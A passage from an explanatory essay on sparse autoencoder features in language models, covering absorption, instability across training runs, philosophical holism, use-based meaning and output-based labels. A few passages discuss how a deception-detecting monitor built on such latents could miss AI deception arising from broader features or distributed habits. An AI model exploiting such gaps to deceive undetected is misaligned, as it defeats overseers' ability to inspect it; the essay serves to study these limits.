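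Poor labels cannot explain the low sensitivity that Tian and colleagues measured, because their method doesn't use labels. A more exact description might fit every activation, but it would have to rely on a difference that human judges mostly failed to see. The dictionary is a more plausible cause. One known fault is feature absorption, in which a general latent such as "math" stays inactive where a more specific one such as "algebra" is active. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries became wider, despite the usual hope that larger dictionaries will separate concepts more cleanly. So more latents alone will not provide the pure features that the defender needs.

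Heindrich and colleagues also suspect that the dictionaries contribute to the problem, in particular through their training objective and the splitting of one complex concept over several latents. Their own comparison suggests that there are other causes too. Linear probes trained directly on the model's activations, without an autoencoder, reached about 0.9 on the original type of question but varied just as widely on the others. A probe can pick up the peculiarities of its training questions, so a general direction for answerability may still exist. Or the model may have no such direction and recognise an unsolvable equation and an unknown celebrity by separate means. In that case, "answerability" is a useful category for people, but better labels or dictionaries would not produce a single feature for it.

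Karne notes that when a latent fails to respond to a Serbian sentence, a more general latent may be active in its place, but leaves this for future work. If so, the model still represents the content, but uses different latents for the two alphabets, and a researcher could discover this only by checking which other latents are active.

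## How a feature's meaning depends on the other features

If one latent takes over from another when the alphabet changes, neither alone shows what the network represents. This is a small illustration of *holism*, the view that an item's meaning depends on its relations to many others in the same system. A two-number example shows how such dependence can arise in a network and how a sparse autoencoder can hide it.

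### One direction for two properties

Suppose a network reads only recipes and legal documents. One number, $c$, is 1 in recipes and 0 in legal documents. Another number, $d$, is 1 on mentions of fish in recipes and on deadlines in legal documents, and 0 everywhere else. Fish and deadlines never occur together in these texts, so the network can save space by storing both along one direction. Two neurons in the next layer read both numbers:

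$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(d + c - 1), \qquad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c)$$

For fish in a recipe, $d = 1$ and $c = 1$, so $A = 1$ and $B = 0$. For a deadline in a legal document, $d = 1$ and $c = 0$, so $A = 0$ and $B = 1$. The arithmetic is the same as in the full-stop example, but there the latent always detected the end of a sentence, whereas here the two cases have nothing in common except $d$. On its own, $d = 1$ means only "fish or deadline", and the value of $c$ determines which.

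A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder on these activations may never notice the ambiguity. One possible dictionary has a latent for $d$ and a latent for $c$. Another has three latents:

$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(d + c - 1), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c), \qquad r = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d)$$

| Text | $d$ | $c$ | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, fish | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipe, no fish | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
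| Legal document, deadline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Legal document, no deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three latents lose no information, because $d = p + q$ and $c = p + r$. They are also sparser. On fish in a recipe, the two-latent dictionary uses both of its latents at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2. The three-latent dictionary uses only $p$. Its strength, and therefore the penalty, is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ if every latent's direction has length 1 and the directions for $d$ and $c$ are perpendicular. The penalty on the other rows is the same for both dictionaries, so training favours the three latents.

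If each latent represented a specific combination of content and context, the labels would be "fish in a recipe", "deadline in a legal document" and "recipe without fish". Each label would be true throughout the data because it includes the context. However, this requires more latents. With ten shared directions and ten kinds of text, twenty latents could describe everything, but a separate latent for every combination takes a hundred.

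Both dictionaries describe the data perfectly, so we can't tell from the data which one contains the network's own features. Someone who thinks that meaning depends on use might prefer $p$ and $q$, since they match the neurons $A$ and $B$, while no neuron in the example computes $r$. The feature $r$ exists only because it makes the description sparser, and it looks like a "recipe" latent with a gap exactly where $p$ is active.

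### Splitting and absorption

Real dictionaries contain latents with gaps of this kind. They also show a milder effect called *feature splitting*, in which a broad latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text.

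Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting using the first letter of a word, which is easy to check. One dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had separate latents for tokens starting with a small "l" and a capital "L". Both labels are accurate, and Chanin and colleagues don't consider this split a problem in itself. But whether any latent fits the label "starts with L" depends on the dictionary.

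A more serious problem is that a latent can be inactive where its label applies. In another dictionary for the same model, one latent seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for forms of the word "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction of a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the first latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as strong on this token as the first latent was on others, so it contributed about as much of the S direction.

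Chanin and colleagues then ablated latents one at a time while the model named the first letter of "short". Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S far more than ablating any other. After they removed the S component from that latent, ablating it made little difference. The latent labeled "short" therefore also carried the information that the word begins with S. Chanin and colleagues coined the term "feature absorption" for this.

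Chanin and colleagues traced absorption to the sparsity penalty using a small artificial dataset with four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only in the presence of another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the latent for the general feature became inactive wherever the specific one was present. The specific latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. These latents correspond to $r$ and $p$ in the recipe example, and they reduce the sparsity penalty for the same reason. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

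An accurate label for the absorbed latent would be "starts with S, unless a more specific latent covers the word". Nobody can apply that label without knowing which other latents the dictionary contains, and the exceptions may differ in another dictionary. A latent labelled "deception" could have the same problem. If one common kind of deception had a separate latent, the general latent might not activate on it.

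An informally proposed experiment would measure how much of a concept is represented outside the latent named after it. The experimenter would set a dictionary's "cat" latent to zero, leave the other latents unchanged, and train a linear classifier to detect cats from them. If the classifier did as well as the deleted latent had, the label would have identified only one of several latents that represent the concept, and suppressing the concept might require suppressing several of them together.

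No one seems to have published this exact test. The nearest evidence again comes from Chanin and colleagues. Linear probes on the full activations recognised first letters better than the best single latent did in every dictionary they compared. They also trained classifiers on groups of up to 15 latents, and adding a second latent clearly improved results for the letter L, but every group included the main latent.

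The result of a deletion test would depend heavily on the texts chosen. Suppose a researcher deletes $p$, the latent for fish in a recipe. If the texts include both recipes and legal documents, the classifier must fail, because $q$ and $r$ are both 0 for a fish recipe and for a legal document without a deadline. If all the texts are recipes, the classifier can be perfect, because $r$ is inactive exactly when there is fish. A classifier for cats could likewise succeed by using latents for vets or whiskers, which tend to be active near mentions of cats without representing them. The test would need texts that mention cats without vets or whiskers, and texts that mention vets or whiskers without cats.

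### Larger dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the hope that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's real units and nothing else. They call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be broken into smaller parts. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

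One test of completeness inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error rose if the smaller dictionary already contained the latent's information, which was then counted twice, and fell if the latent added new information. Many latents lowered the error. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary of 768 had nothing similar. The smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 3.29 where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere.

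To test whether latents can be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents, so that it described each latent as a combination of about four simpler components. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into components for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's components picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components resembled the latents of smaller dictionaries, but they accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions.

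Leask and colleagues give the same explanation as the recipe example. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, so only one is active. Adding latents can therefore take a dictionary further from the simplest units. Leask and colleagues found no size that suits every task, so they conclude that researchers should choose a dictionary's size to suit the task.

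### The same data with a different starting point

A dictionary depends on its size, which researchers choose deliberately, and also on its random seed, which sets the random numbers that training starts from. EleutherAI, a research group, trained pairs of autoencoders with different seeds on the same activations of Pythia 160M, a small language model, in the same order. They matched the latents of the two dictionaries one to one, making the matches as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its partner's. In dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, about 53% were shared. When they added a third dictionary, 35% of the latents in the first still had no counterpart in either of the others.

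*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) later reported a lower figure, 42%, for the same model, layer and dictionary size. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B. Some of the unshared latents have good labels. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on detection. Its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10.

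The label can still be correct, but it describes a unit that another run, equally good by the training objective, would have left out. Paulo and Belrose therefore recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of the features a model uses. Their result came from *TopK* autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents and set the rest to zero. They found that autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty agreed more from run to run.

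*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should report agreement between training runs as routinely as reconstruction error, and build shared benchmarks for it. If a latent does not recur across runs, nobody can reuse its label or replicate findings that rely on it. The paper measures agreement by pairing the latents of two dictionaries and averaging the similarity of the pairs. With carefully chosen settings, TopK dictionaries for Pythia 160M reached 0.80. The average was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. When a language model rated the similarity of paired latents' labels from 1 to 10, the ratings averaged 8.3 for the most similar pairs of latents and 1.7 for the least similar.

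Disagreement between runs doesn't prove that there are no real features. In the same work, Song and colleagues built an artificial dataset from 80 known features and trained dictionaries of 160 latents on it. Each run recovered the known features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, each run had several good ways to represent the same feature.

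### Progress in 2026

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the problem so far. It used 96 TopK dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but about half the latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs and about a tenth in at most 5%.

The tenth of the latents that almost never reappeared mattered little individually. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable latents to compensate for their being active less often. They tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters. Together, though, they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, and each run divided that region differently.

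Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Labels for those latents could score well on detection, the usual test of labels, even though the network had learned nothing. But very few of the latents recurred from run to run, so measuring recurrence revealed a failure that detection missed.

The forum essay *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* raises the concern that an autoencoder might create a latent because something is common in its training text, whether or not the model uses it. In the essay's hypothetical case, an autoencoder trained on games of Risk and Civilization finds a "strategic deception" latent, but the model uses a broader "power dynamics" feature. A monitor built on the latent would miss other deception that comes from the broader feature. The random network in the control processed similar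 text without producing stable latents, so common topics alone don't explain why latents recur. But a recurring latent could still be a pattern in a trained model's activations that its later layers don't use.

Longer training did not remove the unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8%. Pooling latents from several runs worked better. Gerasimov and colleagues kept the latents that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary, which was much more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed the activations almost as well. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a method that needs less compute. It ties each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction during training, which leaves fewer ways for runs to diverge. This increased agreement between runs on Gemma 2 2B. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, reports that often fewer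 than half of the latents stay the same across seeds.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the strongest case for fixed units. It assumes that every activation is a sum of a few "atoms" from a large fixed set. It then proves that, under certain conditions, if a dictionary describes the activations with fewer latents than there are atoms, it must sometimes use at least twice as many latents at once. The paper's example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is useful until the person wants to describe a tree by itself, which needs both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient in the end.

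Under the theory, larger dictionaries should keep the common latents of smaller ones and add rarer ones. In two models that turn a whole text into one list of numbers, about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method for finding important directions, mostly gave no overlap.

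Peng and colleagues found a case of absorption that reversed as the dictionary grew. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent for the initial letter "a" was active on 96% of the examples beginning with "ab". At 2,048 latents, the figure fell to 24%, because a narrower latent was active on most of those examples instead. At 131,072, it was back to 95%. The drop disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more latents at once, so the main cause may be too strict a limit on active latents.

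This seems to conflict with Chanin and colleagues' finding that wider dictionaries have more absorption. Part of the reason may be that Peng and colleagues' largest dictionaries also had four times as many active latents as their smallest. The models also differ, and Peng and colleagues leave testing on residual streams to future work.

Their theorem doesn't apply to the recipe example, where three latents, used one at a time, replaced two latents used together. The theorem requires features to vary in strength independently, but in the example $d$ and $c$ are always 0 or 1. If both could be 0.5, then $p$, $q$ and $r$ would all be 0 and the description would miss the activation completely. A single latent can represent $d$ and $c$ together only at a fixed ratio, so each additional ratio would need another latent. Sparsity should therefore favour separate latents for features that come in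 degrees, such as how much a passage is about coffee, and combined latents for features that are either present or absent, such as starting with S.

### Are word meanings made of features?

Even if a network has atoms, they might not be units of meaning. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) examines what he calls the *feature composition view*, that a language model captures a word's meaning by combining features. On this view, "king" might combine the features "masculine", "royal" and "leader". In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model would remove "ferocious" from the features for "lion" and add "cuddly".

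An autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding up latents, so the latents are parts of the activation, but this does not prove that they are parts of a meaning. Grindrod uses an analogy to answer the argument that it does. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten columns, many columns would be identical, and recombining them could reproduce many words. But a column shared by several words would reflect the font and the position of the letters, not what the words mean.

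Grindrod accepts that latents, unlike strips of paper, often have sensible interpretations, and counts this as evidence for the view. But the random GPT-2's latents could also receive labels with high detection scores, which weakens that evidence.

Grindrod also examines the latents for the word "growing" in a sentence from early in *Moby Dick*, where the narrator describes himself as "growing grim". In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, only four latents contribute noticeably to the word. One responds to forms of "grow", one to words ending in "-ing", one to words that tend to come before "me" or "myself", and one to verbs about the body. Together they describe the word's role in the sentence fairly well. But the "grow" latent supplies most of that description, and it merely repeats the word whose meaning the analysis was supposed to break down. Grindrod chose this example because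 it is unusually clean, which should have helped the composition view.

A random sample of latents from Gemma 2 2B doesn't look like a set of basic meanings. It includes latents for roofing materials, air conditioning and aviation regulations. The largest dictionaries have tens of millions of latents, many more than a language has words, so nothing limits them to a small basic vocabulary.

Any theory that builds meanings out of parts faces an older difficulty, which Jerry Fodor called the *residuum problem*. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, removing "coloured" should leave a meaning. But whatever separates red from the other colours applies only to coloured things, so it picks out red by itself and "coloured" isn't needed as a part. Features also vary in strength, and it is unclear what "king" would mean with its "royal" feature at half strength. Grindrod doesn't endorse a solution.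 The residuum problem seems less severe for the Einstein latent, since "famous German" still has a meaning without "scientist", but even the full list of components doesn't single out Einstein.

Grindrod concludes that latents are not the parts of word meanings and defends holism instead. A language model places words with similar meanings close together, and on this view a word means what it does because of its distances from other words. The standard objection, from Fodor and Ernest Lepore, is that if each meaning depends on all the others, a change to one changes them all, and no two speakers mean quite the same thing by any word. Holists can answer that the speakers' meanings are at least similar, but Fodor and Lepore argue that holists have no adequate account of similarity. Distance in a space of words could provide one only if something determined which space counts, because two words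 can be close in one space and far apart in another.

Grindrod and two co-authors reply that meaning depends on the network of neighbouring words, which many spaces can represent, and not on any particular space. Researchers who work with such spaces judge how similar a word's meaning is in two of them by how many of its nearest neighbours are the same in both, even if the spaces have different numbers of dimensions. Grindrod proposes adding features to this network as further items alongside the words.

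This works only if the features are countable, by which Grindrod means separate, with gaps between them. A feature is a direction, and there is always another direction between any two, which would give the network infinitely many members. Grindrod replies that meaning is not continuous in this way, or at least not entirely. There is no reason to expect a third meaningful feature halfway between a "salt" latent and an "air conditioning" latent.

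That is plausible for salt and air conditioning, but it rests on intuition and leaves open which directions are the separate items. Any single dictionary gives a finite list, but the list changes with the dictionary's size and seed. Grindrod sets aside Leask and colleagues' evidence as preliminary on the grounds that it concerns just two dictionaries, but they studied ten, from two language models.

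The reply to Fodor and Lepore is also harder to apply to features than to words. Two spaces of words both contain "salt", so researchers can compare its neighbours in each. The latents of two dictionaries share no names, so researchers must match them by direction or by the texts that activate them before comparing neighbours. Matching is easy for the half of GPT-2's latents that recur in nearly every run. For those that almost never recur, only the region they share is stable, so a label meant to hold across dictionaries would have to describe that region rather than any one latent in it.

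## Whether a feature's meaning is its use in the network

A latent that recurs in every dictionary might still be a pattern that the later layers don't use. A label could then describe its activations correctly without helping a developer understand how the network behaves. On a different account of meaning, a feature means what the network uses it for.

### The strong feature hypothesis

In 2024 a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, published an essay against what the researcher called the *strong feature hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that all of a network's representations are directions in its activations, and that each of these directions has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If both claims were true, a large enough catalogue of labelled features would describe the network completely, and a developer could check the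 network for safety by going through the catalogue. The researcher, who worked on sparse autoencoders, accepted that networks represent many things as directions but doubted that either claim holds in general.

One of the essay's examples is a loop counter in a computer program. Suppose the program doubles a number five times and uses the counter to keep track. An input of 3 gives 96, and an input of 10 gives 320, but the counter runs from 1 to 5 in both cases. Its values correspond to nothing in the input or the output, so nobody could label it by studying those, but anyone who reads the program can see what it is for. A language model may also compute quantities of this kind between its first and last layers, and labelling them from the text that activates them would miss their function.

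In another example, from the researcher's own work on small language models, some latents seemed to represent whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences where a relative clause follows the noun. Across the whole dataset, however, the texts that most strongly activated these latents suggested a more specific meaning. The researcher argued that the latents don't have that more specific meaning in the sentences under study, where their role in the computation is what matters.

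This observation is informal and comes without figures, and it has another explanation. The word "hens" conveys both a kind of bird and a plural, and a listener may need only the plural. Similarly, a latent could have the same narrow meaning everywhere, even if one part of the network uses only some of that meaning.

The essay also raises a regress problem. Saying that a network recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature tells us where the result appears, but not how the network reached it. Two features could share that label even if one detects only the letters of the alphabet and the other is also sensitive to grammar. And if a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must explain how that feature understands the concept, and citing another feature would raise the same question.

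The researcher's answer draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued against the assumption that a system can use a piece of knowledge only if some part of the system stores it explicitly, as a spreadsheet cell stores a number. A chess player might consult a mental copy of the rule for moving knights, but the player must also be able to apply it. If applying a rule always required consulting another rule, the process would never end, so at some point the player must simply be disposed to move knights correctly. Dennett calls this *tacit* representation.

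The same may be true of properties that matter for safety. Many animals behave as if they were trying to have as many descendants as possible, but they do so through many separate habits, without representing the goal anywhere. If a language model deceived people through separate habits in the same way, a catalogue of correctly labelled features could leave out the deception. That would be a serious gap, but it wouldn't show that any of the labels holds only in some contexts.

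In a later review of the essay, the researcher wrote that its argument should have been stated more confidently and that its title should have called the hypothesis wrong. The researcher added that the regress probably always rules out versions of the hypothesis that give each feature a single meaning, because representations get their meaning from functions, not the other way round.

This claim seems too strong. The regress shows that a label cannot explain how a network understands something, but the label can still be true. A stop sign has its meaning only because of how drivers treat it, yet it means the same thing at every junction.

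### Use in language and in the brain

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that in a large class of cases the meaning of a word is its use in the language. *Functional-role semantics* extends this idea to thoughts, holding that a thought's content depends on what leads to it and what it leads to. For example, a mental symbol means "and" if people who accept two sentences tend to accept the sentence that joins them with the symbol, and vice versa. A latent's role would consist of the inputs that activate it and its effects on later layers.

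Neuroscientists have a similar debate about what it means for a neuron to "code for" something. The firing rate of some neurons in the visual cortex varies with the orientation of a line. The neuroscientist Romain Brette argues in *Rate vs. timing (XIV) The neural "code"* that "codes for" means no more here than "varies with". An experimenter can infer the orientation from the firing rate by using the neuron's tuning curve, a graph of its rate at each orientation, but had to know the orientations already to draw that graph.

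Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, adds that a neural code depends on details of the experiment that the firing rate does not convey. For instance, if the neuron also fires faster for brighter lines, the curve gives the right orientation only at the brightness the experimenter chose. A feature label has the same problem if it works only on the kind of text the researcher took the examples from.

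Brette's reply to critics, *Neural coding* (2019), discusses the example of the heart. Its cells fire faster when a person runs faster, so their firing rate carries information about running speed, but it would be odd to say that they encode running speed. A use theorist can explain that this is odd because the body doesn't use the heartbeat to find out how fast it is running.

Brette also describes a regress in which a code needs a reader, and the reader's understanding then needs its own explanation. This is less of a problem for a language model, because the weight matrices of later layers serve as the readers of a latent. Researchers can inspect these matrices and don't have to suppose that they understand anything.

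The philosopher of neuroscience Burnston concludes in *Functional localisation* that what a neural response represents can depend on context. The example is MT, an area of the visual cortex that textbooks describe as representing motion. Over 93% of its cells also represent an object's approximate distance, many of them even when nothing is moving. The same response can therefore represent motion in one situation and depth in another. Dividing MT into a motion part and a depth part would not give each part a single meaning, because the same cells represent both.

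Burnston therefore recommends describing a brain area by a list of its functions, each paired with the contexts in which the area performs it. Researchers should expect to extend the list. In a new context, they can first hypothesize that the area performs one of its known functions, but they have to test that hypothesis.

The cells in MT resemble polysemantic neurons more than latents. Interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate functions that share the same neurons, so contextualism about MT doesn't automatically apply to a well-separated latent. The MT case does show that knowing what something responds to is not enough to establish what it contributes.

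### Information that the network does not use

Interpretability researchers face the heartbeat problem whenever they train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses probes that predict the state of each square on the board from the activations of Othello-GPT, a model of the board game Othello. A successful probe shows that the information is present, as Dretske's theory requires, but the model might not use it.

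A philosopher, Harding, proposed in 2023 that activations represent a property only if they meet three conditions:

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform a particular task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, in principle, get the property wrong.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets similar standards for belief representations and suggests a way to test whether a model uses one. If the model's answers get worse as the representation becomes less accurate, this is evidence that the model uses it.

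Harding's account makes representation depend on the task. The same activations might represent a noun's number when the model is choosing a verb but not when it is doing something else. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful as explanations. It also argues that no condition about misrepresentation is needed, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains behaviour by itself. But the condition is useful for feature labels. If a feature could never misrepresent, any exception to its label could simply be added to the label, turning "cat" into "cat or small fox at dusk".

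Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the latents most closely related to a probe are also the ones a model uses. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements about cities, inventors, chemical elements and other subjects, and instructed it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". A probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They then used a dictionary of 16,384 latents to break the probe's reading into parts:

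$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{w}$ is the probe's direction, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $f_i$ is its strength.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents in two ways. One ranking used the size of $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$, which measures how closely a latent's direction aligns with the probe's. The other used the average size of

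$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}, \qquad M = \text{logit(True)} - \text{logit(False)}$$

This measures how much a small change in the latent's strength would move the model towards one answer. The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 latents, although chance would give fewer than one. The researchers then ablated different groups of latents and counted how often the model's answer changed.

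| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 latents that ranked high on both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 latents most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random latents | 0.7% |

Removing the 16 latents most aligned with the probe had about half the effect of removing the 16 shared ones, even though it removed more than twice as much of the activation. It mainly changed the probe's output.

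This is partly because alignment ignores how active a latent is. Suppose one latent has an alignment of 0.8 and a strength of 0.1, while another has an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 2. The second contributes more to the probe's reading (0.6 versus 0.08) despite being less aligned. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 latents selected by both alignment and strength, 17.6% of answers changed, compared with 6.1% when they removed the 16 most aligned latents. Information from the probe can therefore help identify what the model uses, but the probe's direction is a poor guide on its own.

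"Truth" would also be a misleading label for the shared latents, whose role in this task is closer to "evidence for answering True". In a sample of 800 statements, removing the latents changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". This didn't make the model more honest, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

The study covers one model, one layer and one dictionary. It also measures only the choice between two answers, so the latents that had little effect on that choice might still matter for another task. Harding's account implies that the claim "the model does not use this latent" is incomplete unless it specifies a task.

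### Labels that describe effects

If a feature's meaning depends on its use, a label should describe what the feature does to the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, developed two ways to write such labels. One, which they call VocabProj, treats the feature's direction $\mathbf{d}$ as if it were the activation after the last layer and converts it directly into a score for every token:

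$$\mathbf{s} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{d})$$

LayerNorm rescales the direction as the model would, and $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits. A language model then writes a label from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random snippets of text with and without the feature amplified, then gives the labeling model the tokens whose logits changed most on average.

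Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with ordinary ones based on activating text. To test how well a label describes a feature's inputs, they had a language model use the label to write sentences that should activate the feature and others that should not. To test how well it describes the outputs, they gave another model three sets of generated texts, one written with the feature amplified and two with random features amplified instead. The model had to pick the set that matched the label, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

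For latents in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, ordinary labels passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj labels and 54.9% for TokenChange labels. The ordinary labels did better on the input test, and labels that combined the methods did better on both tests than labels from any single method.

Describing a feature by both the text that activates it and the words it promotes can help. For example, one feature was active on sentences about business and competition but promoted words about war. Together, these facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

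The researchers also compared activation-based and VocabProj labels for 100 latents by hand. They judged 41% of the pairs similar. In 23%, the two labels described different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23%, the VocabProj label was more general. The remaining 13% had no clear connection. All the labels had already passed both tests, so a random sample would probably include more mismatches.

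An output label can describe a latent that has never been active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that were inactive throughout a large collection of text and used their output labels and associated tokens to write prompts that might activate them. This worked for 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in the MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were a single token after the marker that starts a text, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. But if a latent's meaning depended only on the text that activates it, these latents would have had no meaning before the experiment, although their directions already determined what they would promote.

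### Input features and output features

Many latents respond to one thing and promote another. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured each half with a separate score. Both begin with $\ell$, the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most according to the projection above. If $T$ is the collection of tokens on which the latent is most active, its input score is the share of $T$ that also appears in $\ell$:

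$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they amplified the latent while the model continued the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They took the token in $\ell$ that ranked highest among the model's predictions, with rank $r$ and probability $p$, and calculated

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

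where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is close to 1 if amplifying the latent makes the model almost certain to produce one of the latent's own tokens.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over. A latent in layer 22 promotes the word "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When it was amplified to a suitable strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

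The "primary" latent still has a use. The model continued as if the previous word had been "primary", so the latent seems to represent the current word for later layers, which use it to predict what usually follows. "The current word is *primary*" describes this role well, but a developer who expected the latent to make the model write "primary" would be wrong.

High input scores were most common in early layers and high output scores in late ones. Few latents scored high on both. This helps explain why researchers who choose latents by their activating text often find that steering with them works badly. Arad and colleagues report that removing latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective as in an earlier benchmark. Some of that gain came from differences in set-up, because their results were better than the benchmark's even with no latents removed. Within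 their own set-up, removing the latents improved results by a factor of 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at another.

### Reading a role from the weights

Latents in the middle layers tended to have low scores on both measures. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, suggest what some of them may be doing. Their method needs no text at all. For each latent, it combines the encoder direction $\mathbf{e}$ and the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ with the model's own weights:

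| Question about the latent | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Which input tokens activate it? | $W_E^\top\,\mathbf{e}$ |
| Which output tokens does it promote? | $W_U\,N(\mathbf{d})$ |
| What does it make this token look for? | $W_Q\,N'(\mathbf{d})$ |
| What makes other tokens attend to this one? | $W_K\,N'(\mathbf{d})$ |

$N$ and $N'$ are the model's rescaling steps, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to an attention head in the next layer. The head multiplies $W_Q$ by the activation at one token to get a *query*, and $W_K$ by the activation at another to get a *key*. The better the query and key match, the more information the head brings from the second token to the first. A latent can therefore change where the model gets its information without promoting any particular word.

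Liu and Deng counted a latent as tied to output words if the ten tokens it promoted most were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. Averaged over layers, about a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 met this standard. The share depended on their thresholds, but the pattern across layers was stable. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early latents had a coherent set of output words, while over half did in the last layer. Coherent sets of input words followed the opposite pattern. Attention roles were strongest in the middle layers.

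Liu and Deng tested these predictions by ablating latents and comparing each one's effect with that of a similar latent that lacked the predicted role. At every layer they tested, removing a latent tied to output words changed the logit of its top token more than removing its counterpart did in at least 88% of pairs. Latents with a predicted attention role also had far larger effects on attention than their counterparts. So a researcher can learn something about what a latent does before seeing any text that activates it.

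### What fixed weights guarantee

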